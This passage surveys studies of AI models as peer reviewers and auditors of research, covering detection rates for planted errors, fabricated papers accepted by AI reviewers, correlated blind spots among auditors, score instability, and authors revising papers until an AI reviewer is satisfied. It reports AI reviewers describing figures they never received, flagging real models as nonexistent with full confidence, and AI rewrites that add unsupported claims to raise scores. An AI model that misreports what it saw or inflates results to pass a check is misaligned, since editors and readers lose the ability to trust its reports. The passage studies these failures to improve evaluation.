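Many tests use published papers as their examples of sound work. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, collected 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals in general science, life science and clinical medicine, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Two proprietary and two open models each reviewed every article independently under a blinded protocol. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection.

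One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles. Another did so for all 200, so its recommendation can't be used to tell sound articles from flawed ones.

Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, chosen to suit its field. The models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws, so their harsh recommendations weren't evidence of thorough checking.

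The 75.6% is a false-alarm rate only if the articles were sound, and peer reviewers miss many errors. In one trial that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Some of the 605 harsh reviews may therefore have identified real problems.

Nobody knows how many published papers are seriously flawed. Gusev and Bernal Neira report about 20 retractions per 10,000 papers in 2022 (0.2%). This surely underestimates the share of flawed papers, because many errors never lead to a retraction. Huang's agent raised concerns about a much larger share, roughly two fifths of 111 published physics papers, but the concerns were unconfirmed.

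Models can also allege errors that aren't there. For *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". All three reported clear errors in most of the articles, and one reported them in almost all. When the researchers checked 30 articles, they found only two plausible cases, both too complex for them to confirm.

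A "major revision" recommendation is also hard to score as right or wrong. Journals often request major revisions of papers they later publish, and a reviewer can nearly always think of another useful experiment. To measure false alarms in Hamroun's test, experts would have to check the specific objections in a sample of the reviews.

The detection rates are more informative than the 75.6% because they don't depend on the originals being perfect. Any existing mistake was in both versions, and the models had to find the mistake Hamroun had added. A tester can also use the recommendations, by checking whether a model rejects flawed versions more often than their originals.

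Flawed items mislabeled as sound can greatly inflate an auditor's false-alarm rate, as they did in the code-review benchmark that Farrag corrected. It is therefore worth checking a sample of the items labeled sound, especially those an auditor repeatedly objects to.

### Noticing an error without changing the verdict

An AI reviewer can find an error and still recommend the paper. Nguyen and Bagci measured how much wrong numbers affect review scores, using 60 papers on machine learning, computer vision and language technology that were newer than the reviewers' training data. They made four altered versions of each paper:

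- one number in the text was wrong, so that it contradicted the rest of the paper
- five numbers were wrong
- the same five numbers were missing
- the experiments section and every table were missing

Three sizes of Claude model reviewed the papers, with a fresh session for each review. They scored each paper from 0 to 100, as an estimate of its percentile among conference submissions. The table shows how far the average score fell below that of the unaltered paper:

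| Change to the paper | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong number | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Five wrong numbers | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Same five numbers missing | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| All experiments and tables missing | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Average difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but the score fell by at most about 3 points. For Haiku and Sonnet, this drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. Quoting a number doesn't always mean recognizing it as wrong, and about one in ten reviews of the unaltered papers contained one of the same values by coincidence. Still, the reviews contained information that the scores didn't reflect.

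Before collecting any reviews, Nguyen and Bagci had planned a stricter test of whether five wrong numbers lowered a paper's score by the same amount as five missing ones, to within 3 points. As a control, they decided to count a reviewer model's result only if removing all the experiments and tables lowered the scores it gave by at least 10 points. None of the three models met this condition, so the main test was inconclusive under their rule.

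The control was sensible because, if a score barely changes when a paper loses all its evidence, we can learn little from a small change after five wrong numbers about how the reviewer weighs wrong numbers in particular. The failed control is also notable because Haiku scored papers with no experiments or tables almost exactly as high as complete ones.

The results were very different in an earlier pilot, where models saw the unaltered paper and the version with five wrong numbers side by side. They preferred the unaltered one in 88% to 94% of pairs. They could find the differences and check the arithmetic. An auditor of new work has no correct copy to compare it with, so a test that shows both versions together will overestimate how well the auditor does in practice.

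The scores were also no higher for papers whose errors had been fixed. In the experiment on when to run the number check, papers revised without a check still contained planted errors, while those revised with automatic messages did not. A fresh AI review gave both groups an average score of 27.0. Someone using the score to decide when a paper was ready would have had no reason to prefer the corrected papers.

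Dycke and Gurevych (2026) found something similar when they compared AI reviews of papers with and without flaws in their research logic, meaning mismatches between the results, the interpretation and the claims. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews from any approach they tested.

In an older and more extreme test, *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had an agent write papers about experiments that never took place. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored the papers. The researchers set the acceptance score using 200 real conference submissions.

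With a threshold that matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, the AI reviewers accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the agent had written them. The fabricated papers therefore did at least as well as real submissions. A slightly lower threshold raised the highest acceptance rate to 82%.

At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of the papers. But when o3 raised such a concern, it still gave the paper an accepting score 26% to 52% of the time. o4-mini raised far fewer concerns and gave an accepting score in at least half of those cases.

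Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. On a set of 50 fabricated and 50 real papers, o3 caught 82% of the fabricated papers and wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones when it checked for fabrication as part of a review. When it only checked for fabrication, it caught 98% but wrongly flagged 84% of the real papers, so most of the apparent improvement in detection came from flagging nearly everything.

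These models are well out of date, and they saw only the text of the papers. An auditor with the code and logs would have been much more likely to discover that nobody had run the experiments. The separation between comments and scores is harder to attribute to the models' age, because Nguyen and Bagci found it again in models from late 2026. Jiang and colleagues recommend barring a flagged paper from acceptance unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

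### How much presentation changes a score

Testers can measure the effect of polish by rewording a paper without changing its content and having it reviewed again. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lin Li and colleagues in which rewording alone changed AI review scores. Nguyen and Bagci cite the same study as evidence that rewording just the abstract can raise scores. Rewording does not improve the research being reported, so a higher score is the reviewer's error.

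Ordinary revision is harder to interpret because it changes both the wording and the content. *LLM-REVal* (2025), whose current version uses newer models such as GPT-5.5, reports average scores before and after revision:

| AI reviewer | Human-written papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 → 5.29 | 5.37 → 5.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.21 → 5.47 | 5.73 → 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.77 → 6.04 | 5.65 → 5.92 |

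All six averages rose, by between 0.26 and 0.43 points. Some of the revisions may have fixed real problems, so polish may not explain the whole increase. The researchers had also chosen human-written papers that scored below 6 with all three reviewers. Review scores vary by chance, and papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher the second time even without changes. Reviewing some of the papers again without revising them would show how much of the increase came from this effect.

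*LLM-REVal* also found signs that AI reviewers tend to give lower scores to papers whose main contribution is to expose failures, risks or limitations, even when experts scored them about the same as papers presenting new methods. An author who accurately reports a negative result could therefore score lower than one who describes equally good work more optimistically.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) comes closer to the two-by-two design, because it measured both scores and error detection as the presentation changed. Giving AI reviewers a paper's figures along with its text slightly raised the scores they gave and reduced the share of errors they detected. Figures contain evidence, so a careful reviewer should have found at least as many errors with them. The figures may have made the papers look more complete, or the extra material may have distracted the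 models from the text.

The AI reviewers in that study also described figures they had never received. Testers can therefore easily add a check to any test by leaving out a figure. If the auditor comments on the missing figure as though it had seen it, the tester has good reason to doubt its other comments until someone has checked them against the paper.

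## How AI reviewers compare with human experts

An imperfect AI auditor can still be useful if it does better than the people who would otherwise check the work, or finds problems they would miss. For a research paper, those people are usually two or three experts in the field.

### How many errors people catch

In a 2008 trial, Schroter and colleagues planted errors in three published reports of clinical trials and sent the reports to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each report contained nine major errors, and reviewers found an average of 2.6 (29%), according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each report, and the average number of errors found ranged from 2.58 to about 3 across the reports, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review.

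Journals usually assign more than one reviewer to a paper. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of catching each error, two would catch about half (1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.50) and three would catch about 64%. The real figures would be lower, because some errors are harder than others for every reviewer to catch.

A count of errors can make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws in a paper with nine errors can recommend rejection without listing the other seven. That may be enough for an editor, but an audit should list all nine, or the authors might fix only those two.

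In October 2026, Brian and colleagues gave the 2008 reports to 15 language models. The models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report. Even the weakest model found almost twice as many errors as a typical human reviewer.

Models could have learned about the 2008 reports in training, so Brian and colleagues planted the same 14 types of error in clinical trials published in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, caught up to 99% of the errors in these papers. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol reached 94% and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 86%. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

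Two other Claude models scored the reviews against a fixed list of the planted errors, without knowing who had written each review. An AI judge's own preferences affect the score less when it only has to decide whether a review mentions a particular error.

These detection rates are very high, but they don't measure how much sound material the models also criticized. The errors were also of well-known types. One was a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments, which any clinical trial checklist would cover. The best of four models caught only about 60% of Hamroun's planted flaws, which came from many fields.

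### Rating reviews one comment at a time

Real papers don't come with a list of their errors, so somebody has to judge whether each criticism is right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to judge criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences. The journals had published the original human reviews, and each paper's authors had posted the version that those reviewers saw.

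Three AI agents reviewed the same version. They could read the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publisher's sites so that the agents couldn't find the finished paper or its reviews. Each agent could make at most five comments.

Kim and colleagues split the reviews into 2,960 separate comments. Over 469 hours, the scientists answered up to three questions about each one:

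1. Is the comment clear and correct, meaning that the problem really exists in the paper?
2. If so, is it significant, marginal (such as a typo) or not worth including?
3. If it is at least marginal, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

The composite score is the share of comments that were correct, fully significant and well supported. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst of the human reviews:

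| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer on the composite score, and the other two models scored too close to that reviewer to separate. All three models were wrong more often than that reviewer was, with 13.8% of GPT-5.2's comments incorrect compared with 7.7% of the reviewer's. GPT-5.2 scored higher overall mainly because more of its correct comments were about something important.

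GPT-5.2's lead depends on the ratings of significance, which the scientists agreed on least. When two of them rated the same comments, they agreed on significance 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for correctness. They could probably also tell which comments came from AI, because those had a fixed format with quoted evidence.

The composite measures the average quality of a reviewer's comments, not how much they help the author in total. Human reviewers averaged almost nine comments per paper, including small suggestions that lowered their score. Across all ratings, comments from the top-rated humans met the composite standard 544 times, compared with 259 times for comments from GPT-5.2. The scientists' opinions of whole reviews were also less favorable to AI than the composite. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers and preferred the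 human's on the rest.

### What the AI reviewers added and got wrong

About 26% of the AI comments raised a problem that none of the human reviewers had mentioned. The scientists rated 81.8% of these comments as correct, nearly the same share as for AI comments that matched a human one, but less often rated them highly significant. An AI model did the matching, and the margin of error puts the 26% figure between about 16% and 35%.

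The new comments often came from work that human reviewers skip. On a paper about simulating molecules, one AI reviewer quoted the line of code that solved the central equation, ran it on input with redundant data, and showed that it crashed. A human reviewer of the same paper asked for a comparison with a widely used method and suggested an important application. Both kinds of comment are useful, but only the first is an audit finding that someone else can verify by running a few lines of code.

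A scientist who rated another paper was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared the paper's equations with its code, and admitted that they don't regularly do this themselves because it takes so long.

The scientists also wrote 260 comments about weaknesses, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 types. Five types made up almost three quarters of the total:

- The AI reviewer criticized something that the field accepts as normal (54 comments).
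- It was too harsh or asked for work beyond the paper's scope (46).
- It said that something was missing when the paper contained it (37).
- The three AI reviewers repeated one another (28).
- The review was vague or wordy and didn't say what to change (24).

In one example of the third type, Claude Opus 4.5 said that a paper on air pollution in China had failed to correct a known bias in climate models. The paper included an equation for this correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the agents' limited memory, since an agent that has read more than it can hold summarizes the material and loses details. An auditor could reduce such errors by searching the files again before reporting that anything is missing.

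When an AI reviewer criticizes a field's accepted practice, it is harder to say whether the reviewer is wrong. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who rated this comment agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory that ran the experiment, keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to release them. A specialist would know this, and the authors could do little about it. But a reader outside the field might reasonably side with GPT-5.2, since the result is still hard for outsiders to reproduce. An audit report could state that the details are missing and let whoever sets the standard decide how much that matters.

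### Choosing the better review

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most favorable result for AI. It compares AI reviews with human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts before journal submission. The experts must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The comparison covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews, because ten papers had two.

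Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. The first time, it had only the paper and the instructions that the human reviewers had received. The second time, it had instructions written for an AI model and could search the web.

GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews, overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. An AI judge may favor whichever review it reads first, so King and Worthington ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same review won both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs.

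King and Worthington report that the judges ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of comparisons, both overall and in each area. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

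Li objects to using either AI models or editors as judges. Citing work by Baumann and colleagues, he argues that AI models think alike, so one model is a poor judge of whether another is better than a person. He also argues that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, so they couldn't properly assess the scientific depth of the reviews.

King and Worthington anticipated part of the first objection. They had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, in case GPT-5.5 was responding to the prose, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. The advantage also held among reviews of similar length. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons when GPT-5.5 also had the full paper.

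These checks make it unlikely that style or length explains the result. They don't rule out that the judge and the AI reviewers share criteria for a good review, because rewriting a review changes its wording but not its points. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers raise the same criticisms as one another far more often than human reviewers do. A judge that would have raised the same criticisms may well rate them highly.

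Kim and colleagues also tested how well AI models judge individual comments. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than two scientists agreed with each other. But most comments were correct, so a judge that called every comment correct would have scored about as well. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI judge can recognize incorrect comments.

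Li's objection to the editors is harder to answer. An editor who hasn't studied the methods section can't tell when a review wrongly says a correction is missing, and an editor from another field may not know what the paper's field accepts. Overlooking what is in the paper and not knowing the field's standards were two of the three weaknesses that the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study mentioned most. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the papers, which should catch the first problem but not necessarily the second. The 30 judgments also cover only ten papers.

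In the blog post *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, which also relays several other criticisms, Erz (2026) notes that an AI model generated the areas of comparison and that nobody checked them against areas chosen by people. He adds that the papers were almost all quantitative, although King and Worthington describe the set as including purely qualitative studies. Erz accepts that AI is excellent at reviewing papers and uses it on his own drafts, but he doubts whether it should replace peer review.

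Li's third objection is that no study has tested AI reviews in a normal review cycle, where authors must answer every point. King and Worthington acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers. RapidPeer also tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. The study is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.8 writes feedback that other readers prefer, but it doesn't test whether an editor could rely on that feedback to decide what to publish.

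### What authors think of AI reviews

Authors know their papers better than any editor, so their opinions avoid one of Li's objections. The largest survey comes from AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The organizers added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes the system, which used GPT-5 in several stages and finished all the reviews in less than a day.

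Authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. Verma reports that respondents particularly favored the AI reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions on improving the paper. About half of the responding committee members and chairs agreed that the AI reviews had found problems that people would have missed. Only about one in seven said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and more than half said it had not.

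According to Li's summary, the most common complaints about the AI reviews were weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. These complaints are consistent with the preference for AI on technical accuracy, because a review can be right about many details and still not mention that the central experiment doesn't address the question.

AAAI-26 authors didn't have to answer the AI reviews, so they could ignore trivial objections after reading them. At most journals, they would have had to respond to each one. Li has seen an AI review with more than 30 points. If each took 20 minutes to answer, the full response would take more than ten hours, even if few of the points mattered. Audits have the same problem, because somebody has to investigate every flag.

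Other comparisons differ on which reviews people prefer. Li cites Lemberger and colleagues (2026), in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. King and Worthington cite a comparison on 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite one at a cardiology journal, where two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

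Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally don't think AI reviews are better than human ones. That seems too strong, because respondents to the AAAI-26 survey, by far the largest, favored the AI reviews. But they knew which reviews were written by AI, and they were AI researchers, who may be unusually comfortable with AI feedback.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Brian and colleagues counted how many known errors reviewers found, and the models found far more than people did. Kim and colleagues rated the quality of individual comments, and the best model scored somewhat higher than the human reviewers on one measure and roughly the same on another. King and Worthington and the surveys of authors asked which review people or models preferred, and the answer depended on who was judging.

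A reviewer can be good by one measure and poor by another. Kim and colleagues turned their ratings into an automatic test on 78 papers. It measures what share of an AI reviewer's comments are correct, significant and well supported, and what share of the human reviewers' best comments the AI also makes:

| AI reviewer | Its comments that meet the standard | Best human comments it also makes |
|---|---|---|
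| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.4, allowed 15 comments instead of 5 | 95.5% | 42.3% |

An author with little time would probably prefer GPT-5.4 to Gemini 3.0 Pro, because nearly all of GPT-5.4's comments are worth reading. Someone who wanted to cover as many of the experts' concerns as possible would choose Gemini. Allowing GPT-5.4 more than five comments removed this trade-off, so the limit partly explains its low coverage. Even then, it missed more than half of the best human comments.

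Another common measure is whether the AI reviewer reaches the same verdict as people. In an exploratory study, Verma and colleagues had six OpenAI models review 137 papers submitted to the 2017 ACL conference, which accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly everything, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. The models are old, and the researchers gave them no target acceptance rate. By contrast, Hamroun's models judged even published articles harshly.

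Human verdicts aren't a reliable standard either. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Kim and colleagues note. An AI reviewer could therefore find every serious problem in a paper and still disagree with a committee. It could also match the committee's verdict for reasons unrelated to the paper's errors.

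For an audit, the most relevant measure is how well a reviewer finds errors, followed by whether its individual comments are correct. The two most detailed studies conflict on correctness. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer on each paper, while in King and Worthington's, they made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

Several differences could explain this. Opus 4.8 is newer than the three models that Kim and colleagues used as reviewers. It also worked from a single manuscript, whereas the papers from the *Nature* journals came with an average of 5.5 supplementary files and sometimes thousands of code files, which gave an agent many more chances to lose track of something. Kim and colleagues also compared the AI reviewers with the human reviewer whom the scientists had rated best on each paper. All three models were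 correct slightly more often than the lowest-rated human, although the differences were small enough to be chance.

### Do the results carry over to AI-written work?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns papers that people wrote. The 82 papers in Kim and colleagues' study had also passed review at selective journals, so they probably contained few of the crude faults common in agent-made research, such as a result typed into a script rather than computed.

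AI reviewers will read the code, which should be even more valuable for agent-made work because the paper and the code so often differ. But this advantage disappears if they have only the text. The AI reviews at Agents4Science, the conference for AI-written papers, raised concerns about only 14% of the mismatched claims that Chen and colleagues found. That is far below the rates for clinical trial reports, where the planted errors were visible in the text.

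The complaint about big-picture judgment also seems to apply when AI reviews agent-written papers, since the AI reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study of such papers had the same weakness.

If people take rough writing as a hint to look more closely, they may also catch a smaller share of errors in polished AI-written papers than the 29% they caught in 2008. A fair test would give people and AI auditors the same AI-written papers, with the same code and logs.

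Bai and colleagues came closest to such a test, since agents had produced most of their projects and both the auditing agent and the people could run the code. Together, they reported 138 different problems. If all of these were real, the agent caught 86% of them and the people caught 63%. Both percentages are probably too high, because they leave out any problems that both missed.

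## Errors that AI auditors share, and work tuned to pass them

Adding a second or third AI auditor helps only to the extent that it catches errors the others miss.

### What extra auditors add

Suppose three auditors each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of errors get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all miss the same errors, the team misses 20%, no better than one auditor alone.

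Most teams will be somewhere in between. Suppose that all three auditors are unable to recognize the same 10% of errors, and that each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each auditor still misses 20% overall, but together they miss 10.1%. Adding more auditors with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 10%.

Extra auditors can also raise more false alarms. If three auditors each independently flag 10% of sound items, and people investigate every item that at least one auditor flags, they will investigate 27% of sound items (1 − 0.9³). In the worst case, the auditors miss the same errors but raise different false alarms, so people do much more checking and find no more errors.

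A team of auditors is limited by the errors that all its members miss, and testers can measure these shared misses only on work with known errors. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, for example, the best system alone missed 29 planted errors, but all the systems combined would have missed seven. Overlap in what auditors find isn't a fault, since two good auditors will naturally report many of the same problems.

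Combining different methods can work even better, as it did when Nguyen and Bagci paired recomputing with an AI auditor to check printed numbers.

### How much AI reviewers overlap

Most studies compare what reviewers found rather than what they missed, because real papers don't come with a list of errors. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate reviews of 82 papers, and also paired each comment with every comment by other reviewers of the same paper. Of the pairs from two AI reviewers, 21% made the same criticism of the same thing, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. Each AI reviewer could make only five comments, which may have pushed them all toward the most prominent problems, so the gap might be smaller for longer reviews.

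One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, roughly the same share as a second human did. Three AI reviewers covered 46%, so the second and third together added less than the first. If each had picked up 27% independently, the three would have covered 61% (1 − 0.73³), but any three reviewers would probably fall short of that because some points are easier to notice than others.

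*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR, the machine-learning conference. AI reviews of the same paper had an average text similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews, on a measure where identical texts score 1. Some of this similarity is in the wording. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. But the gap between AI and human reviews grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so stock summaries don't explain it.

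AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The AI reviewers' agreement with each other is more unusual than their low correlation with human scores, because human reviewers also disagree a great deal with each other. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found that one human reviewer's rating at ICLR 2027 had a correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two.

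Baumann and colleagues argue that this agreement is a reason for caution. Human reviewers have different training and expertise, so their mistakes partly cancel out when an editor combines their reviews. Models trained on similar data are likely to share biases, which averaging does not remove.

Human reviews may be losing some of their independence too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that reviews of the same paper increasingly make the same points, even when a detector doesn't flag the reviews as AI-written. Some of those reviewers may have used AI without leaving signs in the text.

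### Unanimous against the conference

In an experiment described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested how shared views affect a final decision. Eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Together, they did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, so they are useful as a panel but provide far fewer than eight independent opinions.

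Nine AI systems then read the reviews and decided whether to accept each paper. In one case, all nine accepted a paper that the conference had rejected, but most rejected it when they read the human reviews instead.

All nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones. If they had disagreed independently, each would have had to disagree about 78% of the time for all nine to do so on 11.2% of papers. Their errors, if they were errors, therefore weren't independent, partly because all nine read the same reviews.

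The adjudicators' error rate is harder to determine. The human reviews had helped the conference reach its decision, so anyone reading them was more likely to reach the same one. Conference decisions are also unreliable, and some of the papers may have deserved a different result. Even so, the experiment shows that nine matching verdicts can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. A team that wants independent audits should therefore collect each auditor's findings before showing it anyone else's.

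### Instability is a different problem

An AI auditor can also give different results when it checks the same work more than once. If each run has an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, at least one of three runs will catch it 87.5% of the time. Repeated runs don't help if the auditor can't recognize the error, because every run will miss it.

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland. They had several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

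Voss considers even a one-point change a failure at "the most basic task", which seems too harsh. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would meet the standard of ten identical scores in a row for only about 57% of papers. Each model's scores stayed within one point for at least 91.5% of papers, so the instability would mainly affect papers near the acceptance threshold.

Stable scores can also be uninformative, since a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would be perfectly stable but useless. Guo had 20 models rate papers on the 1-to-4 scale that ICLR 2027 reviewers used. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while people did so in 60 of 72.

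A larger change can happen when a company replaces its model. Claude Opus 4.6 favored accepting 82% of the papers in Guo's main sample, meaning it rated them 3 or 4. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, favored accepting 12%, compared with 31% of human reviews. Rerunning either version changed the verdict on only one paper. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share rated 3 or 4 fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. Telling both models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't close the gap.

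The two versions still ranked papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers. The newer one was more critical. After a rewrite into a neutral format, its reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of the points against the papers and found that the text supported 83% of the newer model's and 87% of the older one's.

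Opus 5.5 may therefore be the better auditor, even though an acceptance threshold chosen for Opus 4.6 would reject nearly everything if used with Opus 5.5. Guo recommends rechecking any threshold against human decisions for every new version.

### A confident false alarm

AI auditors can share false alarms as well as misses. Jiang and colleagues submitted BadScientist, their study of fabricated papers, to the Agents4Science conference, and in October 2025 the coding agent Claude Code audited its code. The conference's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rates the submission's risk as "high" and lists two critical problems. One is that the code requires OpenAI models named gpt-5, gpt-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which "do not exist in OpenAI's public API as of January 2025".

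All four models existed by 14 October 2025, the date on the audit. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini that April and GPT-5 in August. Claude Code was probably relying on what it had learned in training and treating January as the present.

The mistake affected much of the audit. Claude Code cited the supposedly missing models as a reason nobody was likely to reproduce the results, suggested that the researchers had used private infrastructure, and advised reviewers to ask whether the model names were typos. The other critical finding, that the submission only linked to its experimental results and didn't include them, was correct. Both findings had the same severity label and equally confident wording, so a reader couldn't tell from the audit which to trust.

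The same false alarm seems to have affected another paper at the conference. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), an analysis of the conference's reviews, describes an AI reviewer that gave a paper 1 out of 6 and objected that the paper cited a fictional model, "GPT-5-2025-08-07". The model was probably real, since the name includes GPT-5's release date, but the analysis presents the objection as a success for AI fact-checking. According to the accompanying post, its author had asked ChatGPT to analyze the data, so one AI system may have repeated another's mistake.

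All 751 AI reviews at the conference rated their own confidence 5 out of 5, even when they reached opposite conclusions about the same paper. Editors therefore could not use the stated confidence to decide which reviews to believe.

Whether a model exists is a mechanical question, and an auditor could have settled it by checking OpenAI's current list of models. More AI auditors answering from memory might have raised the same false alarm if their training data had also ended before the models came out. An auditor that can't look up a claim should report it as unverifiable.

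### Revising until the reviewer is satisfied

So far, the auditor has been examining work that nobody had tuned to pass its audit. But many authors now run an AI reviewer on their own drafts and revise until it reports no more problems. Suppose a paper has ten errors and the reviewer can recognize eight of them. The author fixes those eight and submits the paper to an auditor that uses the same model, which finds neither of the two remaining errors.

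The paper is much better than it was, but the auditor now detects neither of the two remaining errors, even though it would still catch 80% of the errors in a fresh draft. The journal can therefore learn almost nothing about those two errors from the auditor's approval. To learn more, it would need an auditor that misses different errors, such as a program that recomputes the numbers or a person who knows the field.

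Authors can also improve a score without fixing anything. Baumann and colleagues had AI models rewrite 60 papers in response to an AI review, without running any new experiments. The AI reviewers' scores rose by a modest 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, averaged over 24 combinations of models and instructions. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some of the more substantial ones added interpretations that the results didn't support, so some of the increase came from changes that made the papers less accurate.

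In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu and colleagues model what might happen if many authors and reviewers adapted to each other. Authors choose between work designed for acceptance and more exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and "proxy" assessment, which relies on easily checked signs of quality. People or AI systems could do either.

Let *x* be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that use proxy assessment. Two equations describe what each group gains:

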